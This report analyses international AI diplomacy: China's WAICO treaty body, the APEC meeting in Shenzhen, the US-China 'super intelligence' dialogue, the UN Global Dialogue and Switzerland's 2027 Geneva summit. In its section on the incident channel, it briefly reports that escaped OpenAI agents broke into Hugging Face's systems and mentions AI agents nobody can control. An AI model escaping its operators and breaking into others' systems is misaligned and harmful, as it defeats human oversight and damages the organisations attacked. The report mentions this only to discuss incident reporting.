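
| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
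| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Most of the later members signed on 31 July, several of them at a joint meeting with a Chinese assistant foreign minister, according to Fudan University (2026).

No member of the G7 or the European Union is on the list. India, which competes with China to speak for developing countries, is also absent, as are Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the next two hosts in the AI summit series. Only four of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration have joined: Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya.

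Kenya is the most interesting of the four because it also belongs to the international network of AI testing institutes that has left China out. Its government evidently does not think it has to choose between the two.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is closer to 40% by ordinary figures, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that. China is the only member with a company among the leading developers of frontier AI.

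### How a standing organisation differs from a summit

China chose a slower and more formal route than asking its guests to endorse a declaration, as Britain did in 2023. That choice changes what the host can do afterwards.

| | AI summit | WAICO, once in force |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | The host's invitation | A treaty |
| Who takes part | Whoever that year's host invites | Any state that joins, plus observers |
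| Who decides | The host drafts, and each government endorses or declines | The Council |
| Between meetings | No permanent staff | A Secretariat in Shanghai |
| Next year's location | Another country | Headquarters stay in Shanghai |

Under this arrangement, China gives up some of a host's freedom to choose its guests. Britain could keep a guest out of the second day of its summit, and South Korea could leave Russia off the list for its military summit. China will not be able to exclude a WAICO member it has quarrelled with unless the agreement lets the Council suspend members.

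In return, China gets a forum that stays in the country after the first meeting. India announced seven voluntary initiatives in New Delhi, but it had no summit staff to run them and will not host the next summit. A secretariat can keep a training programme going for years. It also employs people, keeps records and builds contacts in ministries abroad, and this one will be based in a Chinese city.

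The main drawback of ratification is delay. India collected its endorsements within days of the New Delhi summit. China took almost four months to ratify its own proposal, even though its legislature was never likely to refuse. Members with more independent parliaments may take years.

WAICO's founding treaty is binding, but that does not make its rules on AI binding. Governments that ratify it accept the duties of membership, which in most organisations include paying contributions and respecting the status of the staff. They could meet such duties without testing any AI models. If the Council later adopts guidelines on AI safety, these may be as voluntary as the commitments in the Bletchley Declaration.

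### Help for poorer countries, or influence over them

Xinhua reports that Xi called WAICO an answer to "the call of the Global South", a common term for developing countries. That description is partly fair. Most of the summits on frontier AI gave poorer countries little say over how the leading developers test their models, and a government without data centres or engineers may care more about training people than about thresholds for catastrophic risk. SESEC lists building AI capacity in developing countries as the first of WAICO's three priorities. The others are matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work.

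Guterres lent WAICO some respectability in Shanghai, where he called it a "natural development" of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and said every nation needed a seat at the table. A Secretary-General would find it hard to snub a permanent member of the Security Council, so his attendance is weak evidence of enthusiasm at the UN. It does suggest he saw no need to treat WAICO as a rival.

Others see the organisation mainly as a way for China to gain influence. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which relays the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes it as a push to shape how technology is governed outside the UN system. That is in tension with China's stated position. A month before the signing, a senior planning official said that China supported the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI, according to China Daily's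 *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). The two positions are compatible if WAICO mostly trains people and finds suppliers, but they would be harder to reconcile if it began to write rules.

Ma said in 2025 that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. The priorities SESEC lists a year later don't include this task. China may have dropped it because prospective members wanted practical help more, or it may have decided to raise the subject once the organisation was running.

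SESEC worries that members will adopt Chinese standards without voting for them, and compares WAICO with China's Belt and Road programme. For example, a health ministry in a member country might send its engineers to Shanghai for training, where they would learn on Chinese models. WAICO's matching service would then put the ministry in touch with a supplier, probably a Chinese one, since China is the only member with a frontier industry. If the ministry wrote its rules around the system it bought, switching to another a few years later would mean retraining staff and rewriting the rules. Nobody would have forced the ministry to do any of this, and its patients might well be better off.

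The two readings can both be true, because governments often gain influence by providing useful help. The United States is trying something similar. In July 2025, three days before Li proposed WAICO, the Trump administration published a plan to export complete packages of American AI to friendly countries. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts an inclusive Chinese approach with an American one built on export controls. That contrast flatters China and omits that the United States is also selling AI abroad.

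An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI capacity, and that it "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

The help China has announced so far is modest. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review. That is 1,000 a year, or about 27 for each of the other 37 members if no other countries received any. That many places would help a small country like Lesotho but make little difference to one as large as Indonesia.

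Better evidence should come once WAICO opens. The Chinese government's description will look fair if the Council gives each member an equal vote, the Secretariat hires widely and the matching service lists Indian, French or American suppliers. But if China pays for nearly everything, appoints the senior staff and supplies the products, the critics will have the better case.

### APEC in Shenzhen

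Hosting Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) was a different kind of job for China. The group has 21 members, which it calls "economies" because Hong Kong and Taiwan are among them. A different member hosts and chairs the meetings each year. As members, the United States and Japan were entitled to attend the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026.

China could still steer the discussion. EconoTimes notes that Beijing linked the year's theme to four of its own global initiatives, including one on governance. A Chinese diplomat, Chen Xu, chaired the senior officials who prepared the meeting. Chen said members had reached "an important consensus" on AI and had for the first time discussed the role of data in its growth, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). The choice of city also helped, since Shenzhen is the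 centre of China's hardware industry and a humanoid robot served coffee to the journalists there.

At the previous year's meeting, South Korea had persuaded APEC's leaders to adopt an initiative on AI, and Xi had promoted WAICO there. China therefore inherited AI as a topic and could choose only which parts of it to emphasise.

APEC works by consensus, which limits a host more than the guest list does. France could publish the Paris statement after the United States and Britain refused to sign it, but an APEC host needs every member to agree to a joint declaration. In 2018, in Papua New Guinea, a dispute between the United States and China left the leaders without one for the first time.

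China avoided that embarrassment. The leaders adopted the Shenzhen Outlook on 19 November, according to People's Daily's *Full text* (2026). Any language on AI had to be acceptable to both Washington and Beijing. Chen's account two days earlier indicates that the officials had agreed on the "safe deployment and responsible application" of AI. Both governments can support those words without agreeing on who should decide what is safe.

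Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Donald Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control. Neither position was new. Xi could easily make that call as host, because he asked for nothing specific and left Trump to be the one who refused.

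Xi also told the leaders to keep trade and the development of technology open, according to BNN Bloomberg's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). A host can arrange the speeches, but it can't control what a guest's government does at home that week. On 16 November, as delegations were arriving and before Xi made these remarks, the US government had already tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

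China also could not keep attention on its chosen subjects. A meeting between Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin on the second day overshadowed everything else at APEC, including AI, though China may not have minded because it had arranged that meeting too.

Unlike China, which uses its role as host to put AI governance on the agenda, the United States has used its 2026 G20 presidency to keep the subject off. It has asked the group not to govern AI, Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

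### The direct track between Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration rejected global rules while negotiating with China directly. The two governments first discussed AI in their trade consultations in September 2026, during the eighth round, held in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This was also their first official discussion of AI under Trump, but American and Chinese officials had met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

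At the September talks, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. After Xi's later state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

The governments described this agreement differently. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change Trump had been promoting. Two days after the announcement, Guo still called the new arrangement the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Guo also said the UN should have a central role in governing AI.

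Michael Kratsios, who had led the American delegation in New Delhi, drew the opposite conclusion. In remarks that Stan quotes, he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States presented the talks as an alternative to the wider system that China described them as part of.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the clearest idea of what the officials might discuss. He mentioned protocols for critical threats, such as AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. The Paris and New Delhi declarations avoided these subjects.

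Some coverage has gone further and referred to agreed "minimum guardrails", but the phrase does not appear in the White House statements that Stan quotes or in Guo's remarks to The Express Tribune. Until one of the governments uses it, it is safer to assume that they have agreed only to talk and to keep a communication channel open.

It is also unclear whether the two countries have held the round they promised. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. On 11 November Bessent said that the two countries had launched a new dialogue on AI, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He may have meant that officials had met, or only have been describing the September agreement. Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen eight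 days later, but their conversation was not a working session of specialists.

A more basic gap in the incident channel is that the White House did not explain what counts as an incident. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another American company, and it is hard to tell whether the September agreement would have required Washington to inform Beijing. Washington might have had good reason to do so, since agents that can break into one company's systems can presumably break into a Chinese company's too, but it would also have had a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the break-in would have revealed to a rival what American models could do.

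### Direct talks and the need for summits

If the United States and China can discuss severe AI risks on their own, other governments might wonder whether inviting China to a summit is worth the trouble. Almost all frontier AI comes from companies in these two countries. No summit declaration has provided an emergency contact for when a model escapes. Two delegations can speak more frankly than a hundred and share technical details that neither would disclose to a large audience.

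But the direct track is fragile. The 2024 talks in Geneva did not lead to a second round, and the new dialogue began inside trade negotiations, where a dispute over tariffs or chips could easily interrupt it. The track also helps only the two governments that take part. If someone used a Chinese model to attack a hospital in Brazil or Germany, that country's government could not use the track itself. It would have to ask Washington or Beijing to raise the matter, or approach a Chinese official on its own, and a summit is still one of the better places to do that.

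Bilateral agreements can also help a larger meeting reach agreement. In November 2014 the United States and China jointly announced their targets for greenhouse gas emissions. That removed other countries' main excuse for holding back, and almost 200 governments adopted the Paris climate agreement a year later.

AI has not followed this pattern so far. China did not endorse the ministers' statement in Seoul about a week after the Geneva talks. After Biden and Xi reached an understanding on nuclear weapons in Lima, China did not support a broader version at the UN. It seems to treat its concessions to Washington as bilateral matters.

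The American position is a bigger obstacle. In 2014 both governments wanted a global climate agreement, whereas Kratsios has said in advance that the United States does not want the AI talks to lead to a global agreement. A future summit host could probably get around this by borrowing something from the talks too narrow and technical for either power to mistake for global governance. An agreed definition of an AI incident would be the obvious choice, because Washington and Beijing would need one anyway to make their channel work, and other governments could use it in their own reporting systems without joining anything.

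## Geneva, 2026 and 2027: a UN dialogue open to all and a summit by invitation

Two large intergovernmental meetings on AI are taking place within a year of each other at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. China was entitled to attend the first, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, because it is a member of the UN. It needs an invitation from the Swiss government to attend the second, the Geneva AI Summit in June 2027.

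| | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Geneva AI Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 6–7 July 2026 | 21–22 June 2027 |
| Basis | A General Assembly resolution | A decision by the Swiss government |
| Which governments | All UN members | Those Switzerland invites |
| Who sets the agenda | Two co-chairs, after consultations | Switzerland |
| Result | A summary by the co-chairs | Not announced |
| Next meeting | New York, May 2027 | United Arab Emirates, 2028 |

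### A mandate to talk

UN members promised to hold the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy from 2024. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. The resolution covers only civilian AI. The Dialogue is meant for governments and others "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The EU called the Dialogue the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on the subject in its opening statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

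The UN dialogue was held in Geneva, but Switzerland had no special say over the programme. The president of the General Assembly appointed one co-chair from a developing country, Egriselda López of El Salvador, and one from a developed country, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia (United Nations (2026)). They spent the spring consulting governments on the agenda. At one session in New York in May, EU diplomats commented on the proposed groups of topics, the first of which covered AI's opportunities and its social, economic, ethical and cultural effects (European Union's *EU Statement* (2026)).

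In the consultations, governments ranked building AI capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The co-chairs had to make room for both priorities, whereas a summit host could have settled the matter by choosing a theme, as India did when it moved the New Delhi summit away from safety.

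CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries came, with more than 60 ministers. Reports on the opening day had put the number of countries at more than 170. The co-chairs wrote a summary of the discussion on their own authority, much as Britain did as chair at Bletchley Park. Governments did not negotiate a text, so China could attend and speak but had nothing to endorse.

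The summary may still have some effect. Oweke (2026) explains in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that the summaries from Geneva and New York will feed into consultations between governments on common priorities. Those consultations will inform a review of the Compact, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. At the review, governments could decide that future Dialogues should negotiate an outcome, or even start work on a treaty, but they could also end the UN's work on AI governance. Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries and is sympathetic to the process, but the timetable alone suggests that it won't produce rules soon.

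The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. According to Brookings, its current mandate covers only one more meeting. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that a new Secretary-General could neglect the Dialogue but not abolish it, because it rests on a General Assembly resolution. Chatham House accepts that the process cannot bind the United States or China, and sees more promise in technical work among other countries, such as work towards the basic level of compatibility between national systems that Costa Rica suggested for 2027. This could include shared terms, comparable categories of risk and compatible incident reports.

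### China and the United States at the Dialogue

Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke on the first day in a session on the gap in AI capacity. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), he asked governments to keep the UN as the main channel and focus on capacity building. He also defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". Jia did not name the United States, but his definition would serve as a reply to JD Vance, who in Paris had warned other governments against buying technology from authoritarian states.

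Jia finished by promoting the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which opened 11 days later. In the ministry's short account, he made no new commitment and said little about safety beyond calling for a "secure" and "reliable" future.

China could also count on support from a large bloc. Uruguay delivered G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). The G77 is the developing countries' negotiating group at the UN, and China works with it but does not consider itself a member. At a summit, a bloc like this has influence only if the host invites enough of its members.

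The United States had the same right to a seat but opposed the whole project. At a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue's formal launch in September 2025, it was the only country to object, while China spoke in favour, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated the objection in New Delhi, saying that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The United States still took part in Geneva, but it sent working-level officials and no senior political figure.

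The UN could do little to make the Dialogue more attractive to Washington. India had won American endorsement in New Delhi with a declaration that did not contain the word "governance", but the UN co-chairs could not drop the word because it was in their meeting's title and in their mandate.

### China's resolution on AI capacity

China achieved its best-known success on AI at the UN without hosting an event. Any UN member can propose a General Assembly resolution, and China proposed one on international cooperation in building AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024, with American support. China had co-sponsored the American resolution on AI that March.

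The resolution encourages richer countries to help developing ones with AI skills, infrastructure and research. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which China can cite against American export controls. The Biden administration evidently thought the phrase too general to worry about. Like most General Assembly resolutions, this one is a recommendation, and it provides no money.

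China has used the General Assembly resolution ever since. Chen Jiachang referred to it in his speech in New Delhi, and Beijing claimed that the Paris statement praised it. China and Zambia also set up a group of friendly countries at the UN to keep the subject under discussion. A summit host has about a year to promote its ideas before the next host takes over, but a government can cite a General Assembly resolution indefinitely.

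The resolution's effect is harder to judge. Governments ranked capacity building first in the consultations for the Dialogue, as China wanted, but most UN members are developing countries that had good reasons to want help with AI before China proposed anything. China probably gained more by putting its name to a popular demand than by persuading anyone.

### The UN scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the same resolution as the Dialogue. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and assess existing research without recommending particular policies. More than 2,600 people applied. The Secretary-General proposed the final list, with no more than two members of any nationality, and the Assembly had to approve it.

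Approval would normally have been a formality, but the United States asked for a vote. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, as did most American allies. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach by the UN.

The panel's two Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud computing business. The panel also includes two Americans, despite the American vote, and Yoshua Bengio.

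China has a larger role in the UN panel than in the International AI Safety Report. Two of the 40 experts responsible for the UN panel's assessment are Chinese, whereas China's role in the report is one nominee on its advisory panel. Neither arrangement gives Beijing a veto over the findings, though a scientist whose career depends on Chinese institutions may find it hard to sign a conclusion that Beijing dislikes.

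The panel published a preliminary report just before the Dialogue. According to Chatham House, the report found no robust way to evaluate autonomous AI agents, and also covered AI-generated child abuse images and the environmental cost of data centres. It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI worldwide and described governance as largely voluntary. Participants in a Brookings discussion in July thought the report had moved the UN beyond capacity building and into safety and security. If they are right, China's preference for the UN does not guarantee it a forum limited to development.

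### Switzerland prepares its summit

During the UN Dialogue, Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, announced the dates of the Geneva AI Summit. Rösti had attended the summits at Bletchley Park and in Paris, and the Swiss government had announced in June 2025 that it intended to hold one in Geneva (Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025)).

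Switzerland's reasons for hosting the summit are unusually well documented, because its communications and foreign ministries (UVEK and EDA) have had to release internal drafts from 2025 under freedom of information rules. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) describes Switzerland as a bridge-builder in a world at risk of splitting into spheres of influence. The ministries also wanted to show off Swiss research and encourage small Swiss companies to use AI.

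Much of the ministries' argument was about Geneva itself. They worried that UN headquarters was trying to move digital policy to New York, that Gulf and European cities were courting international organisations, and that American policy under Trump was shrinking the ones already in Geneva. They argued that an AI summit would help the city keep its international role. These local and economic interests give Switzerland a reason to want both Washington and Beijing to attend.

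To host the summit, Switzerland first had to persuade India. UVEK and EDA explain that the summit series has no formal procedure for choosing hosts, only an informal "troika" of the previous, current and next ones. Swiss officials had been in touch with the Indian organisers since December 2024. They co-chaired one of India's working groups and planned a joint event at the World Economic Forum in Davos. They also budgeted CHF 130,000 for the campaign, including a stand at India's expo. Other countries wanted to host too. India had still not given a firm answer by December 2025 and did so only in New Delhi in February.

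BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, then said Switzerland would work closely with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. The Emirates' contribution to the Geneva summit is not yet public.

On 12 August 2026, the Swiss government chose two priorities for the summit under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust": AI as a source of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says this framework is meant to leave room for new developments. Companies, researchers and campaign groups can help prepare the summit through a series of earlier events called Road to Geneva.

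The government also appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. She is a physicist who led CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Her job is to shape the summit's direction, bring in senior participants and suggest outcomes. CERN is a sensible background for this because scientists from rival countries have worked there for decades. Such cooperation has limits, as CERN showed when it stopped working with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

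The summit will be cheap by the standards of the series. The Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about CHF 6 million, while the two ministries put the cost of the British summit at about CHF 43 million. The ministries proposed a meeting of ministers because security and protocol for presidents and prime ministers would add several million francs. In August the government called the summit "high-level" but did not say whether it would invite heads of government.

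Private sponsors are paying part of the cost. A draft price list offered companies that paid CHF 250,000 or more a place on a panel in the official programme and six admissions to the main summit. The Swiss Federal Council has since promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes. Fundraising began with Swiss organisations, and sponsors need a clear link to Switzerland, so Chinese developers are unlikely to be prominent sponsors.

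### Guests, rivals and a final text

The Swiss government named no guest countries in the plans it had published by August 2026. It did not mention China or the United States, or say whether governments would endorse a declaration.

Thomas Schneider, a senior official at the Office of Communications, came closest to promising that China would be included. On the last scheduled day of the New Delhi summit, he said that Switzerland looked forward to working "with all countries and all stakeholders from the global north, south, east and west" (Schneider, 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*). Switzerland would find it hard to leave China out after saying this, but it could work with China before the summit without inviting it to every session.

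According to the internal drafts, admission to the main summit is by invitation only, and the organisers budgeted for lunch for about 2,200 people. Britain could blame a small venue for its short guest list, but Switzerland has enough room to invite every UN member as well as companies and researchers.

The drafts never name China. In their account of the Paris summit, the ministries list the United States, the EU, India, Canada and France as important participants that took clear positions, but omit China, although it had sent a vice-premier. They cite US chip export controls as an example of measures that could deepen polarisation. Little can be inferred from this, since the papers were meant to persuade other Swiss ministers to approve a budget.

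According to a brochure for sponsors, working groups would make concrete progress before the summit, for instance by producing declarations or agreements. In August the government spoke only of "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches". That wording allows for a declaration like those of Paris and New Delhi, several smaller texts that different groups of countries could join, or no final text at all. The smaller texts would best fit Schneider's plan to find areas where countries already agree and then take practical steps there.

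The Swiss description of the summit's subject has also softened. In February Parmelin said the summit would focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM. A day later Schneider said the focus was still undecided. The priorities announced in August mention neither law nor human rights. The change may have been a way to keep the United States interested, or the result of consulting many ministries and sponsors. By contrast, the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes workshops on the summit where participants from every region wanted human rights to be its foundation.

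### How much neutrality helps

Swiss officials present neutrality as an advantage for a host, and a foreign ministry adviser connected it with the summit's name. The argument is that a country outside the main alliances can invite rivals without having to justify it to allies. Britain's experience gives this some support. Its allies reportedly objected to its plan to invite China, and Britain then kept China out of the leaders' session on the second day. Switzerland is not in NATO, the EU, the G7 or the international network of AI testing institutes, so it has no obvious group of close partners to gather for a similar session.

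American and Chinese officials have also met in Geneva before, to discuss AI in 2024 and trade in 2025. But their governments had already decided to talk to each other and mainly needed a place to meet. The host of a summit must also choose the subject, and often a text.

The history of the series weakens the Swiss argument, because every earlier host invited China, and those hosts included close American allies and China's rival India. France, a NATO member, received the most senior Chinese delegation. Neutrality might make an invitation easier to defend, but no earlier host needed it to invite China.

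Swiss neutrality is mainly a commitment to stay out of wars, and Switzerland does take positions on how governments should use AI. At the UN Dialogue, Rösti spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. Switzerland chaired the group in 2026, and China is not a member. Rösti warned of arbitrary surveillance and disinformation, La Télé reported. In New Delhi, Schneider promoted the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy. Schneider had led the negotiations on the convention, and China took no part in them. Such criticism probably won't keep Chinese diplomats away, since they are used to it and came to Bletchley Park despite harsher remarks from British ministers, but it could make a shared text harder to agree on.

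Switzerland is also exposed to pressure from Washington. In August 2025 the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods and lowered it to 15% only after months of negotiation. A small exporter without allies may find it harder than a large one to resist an American demand about the guest list. There is no public evidence that Washington has made such a demand, and the United States has attended every summit in the series alongside China.

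A more direct test of Swiss neutrality came in June 2024, when Switzerland hosted a summit on peace in Ukraine at the Bürgenstock resort. By then it had adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia, and Moscow no longer regarded it as neutral. Switzerland did not invite Russia, which had already said it would not come. China was invited but stayed away because it wanted a conference that both Russia and Ukraine accepted. The summit was far more sensitive than one on AI, but in either case, calling the host neutral has little effect on a rival that does not see it that way.

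The United States may be a more difficult guest than China at the 2027 summit. China has attended every summit so far and would find much to like in a meeting about prosperity for all. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, yet the Swiss Federal Office of Communications describes the event as an international summit on that subject. Switzerland also wants other countries to rely less on both powers. An official Road to Geneva conference in November 2026, C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), was about how middle powers can cope with American and Chinese dominance, and Parmelin has urged smaller countries to "organise" so that a few large ones do not control AI governance.

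## What hosts could and could not do, compared across the cases

Hosts chose their guests in different ways and got different answers from China and the United States.

| Meeting and host | How guests got in | China's rank and sessions | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 (military): Netherlands | Invitation | Government delegation | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
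| Bletchley Park, November 2023: Britain | Invitation to 27 countries and the EU | Vice-minister, not in the leaders' session | Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, May 2024: South Korea and Britain | Invitation, using the Bletchley list | Ministers' meeting only | Ministerial Statement | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 (military): South Korea | Invitation, but not to Russia | Deputy head of a foreign ministry department | Blueprint for Action | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
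| Paris, February 2025: France | Invitation, with over 100 countries present | Vice-premier, alongside the leaders | Paris statement | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 (military): Spain | Invitation | Deputy head of a foreign ministry department | Pathways to Action | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi, February 2026: India | Invitation to about 140 countries | Vice-minister, spoke in the plenary | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
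| Geneva, July 2026: United Nations | All UN members by right | Ambassador | Co-chairs' summary | Nothing to endorse | Nothing to endorse |
| Shanghai, July 2026: China | Any state may join | Foreign minister | Treaty founding WAICO | Signed and ratified | Did not sign |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: China | APEC members by right | President, as chair | Shenzhen Outlook | Agreed | Agreed |
| Geneva, June 2027: Switzerland | Invitation | Not announced | Not announced | | |

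Hosts have found it much easier to get China to attend than to get China and the United States to endorse the same text. China attended all seven completed summits to which governments were invited. It endorsed four of the seven texts and the United States endorsed five, but they endorsed the same text only three times, in The Hague, at Bletchley Park and in New Delhi.

### Why governments choose informal agreements

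Hosts have so much freedom because governments prefer to keep these agreements informal. *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (Lipson, 1991) gives four main reasons for that preference: governments can agree quickly, keep the deal quiet, avoid the political fight over ratification, and change or abandon the deal later.

Countries can agree on a non-binding declaration much faster than on a treaty. Lipson notes that the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests took eight years to complete. Britain announced its AI summit in June 2023, and 28 countries had endorsed a declaration by 1 November. The test ban was harder to agree on because it stopped governments from doing something they wanted to do, so China's own organisation, WAICO, is a fairer comparison. Sixteen months after China proposed it, only one founding member had ratified its treaty.

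Ratification is especially difficult in the United States, where a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. No president has needed the Senate's approval for an AI summit declaration. This made it easy for the Biden administration to endorse the Bletchley Declaration, and it meant the Trump administration had nothing to repeal.

Secrecy matters less at AI summits, because the host wants everyone to read the declaration. Lipson's best-known example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Americans privately told Moscow that they expected to remove their missiles from Turkey. Summit hosts use a milder form of secrecy, negotiating in private and publishing only the result. This lets a government give up a phrase without anyone at home noticing, and it means outsiders rarely learn who removed what, as with the wording that Britain failed to change in Paris.

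An informal promise can hold for years, even between enemies who are legally free to leave it. The American Senate never ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. In 1981 the Reagan administration said that it would not undercut the treaty if the Soviets showed the same restraint. The United States kept within the overall limits until December 1986, then exceeded them and blamed Soviet violations. A similar promise about AI would be harder to check, because each side could count many of the other's missiles by satellite, and nobody can count dangerous AI experiments that way.

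Non-binding agreements are less credible than treaties because, on Lipson's account, a state that signs a treaty openly stakes its reputation on keeping it. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made a similar argument in 2000, which Ku and Diehl (2009), in *International Law*, summarise as a choice between forms of law with different advantages. Binding law makes promises more credible, while softer forms are easier to agree on when governments want different things or are uncertain about the future, and both conditions apply to AI.

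Guzman, a legal scholar, still finds it puzzling that governments would deliberately weaken their promises to each other, which are already hard to enforce.

Verdier, in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, identifies a more specific drawback of informal agreements, which matters a good deal for China. Suppose a government wants to cooperate but does not know whether its partner is sincere or plans to cheat. In a formal agreement, a sincere partner can prove itself by taking on a burden in advance, such as ratification, or by accepting a penalty for breaking its word later. Informal agreements are meant to avoid both, but this lets a partner who plans to cheat sign as easily as a sincere one.

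China's endorsement in New Delhi is poor evidence of its intentions because it was non-binding, and the same is true of America's. To learn more, a host would have to ask for a more demanding commitment, such as published safety tests on a leading model, which countries would be much more likely to refuse.

These explanations assume that all the governments choose informality for good reasons. *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger 2016) offers less flattering reasons. Officials may prefer an informal body because politics at home rules out a formal one, or because it leaves them freer to act on their own. Governments may also disagree about how formal a body should be, and then power helps to decide whose preference wins. This fits the recent history of AI quite well, since the United States rejects formal global governance while China has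 founded an organisation by treaty. The AI summits' lack of rules therefore does not suit everyone equally.

The AI summits are loosely organised even by the standards of informal diplomacy. *Organization without Delegation* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2013) studies bodies such as the G7 and G20, which have no founding treaty or permanent secretariat but do have regular meetings and a recognisable group of members. It excludes conference series because attendees are "invited guests to a discussion" and not members. By that test, China has attended four AI summits as a guest.

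### Choosing guests, sessions and dates

A host's most obvious power is choosing whom to invite. When South Korea held its military AI summit in 2024, it invited China and left out Russia. No host of a UN meeting could have invited one and excluded the other. But a host can't make a country attend, and China stayed away from Switzerland's summit on peace in Ukraine the same year.

A host can also invite a country to a summit but exclude it from some sessions. Britain did this at Bletchley Park, where it could claim China as a participant while agreeing testing plans with its allies in a separate session. Governments in such a session can make promises only for themselves, so Britain shielded the discussion from China but lost any chance of including Chinese developers in the result.

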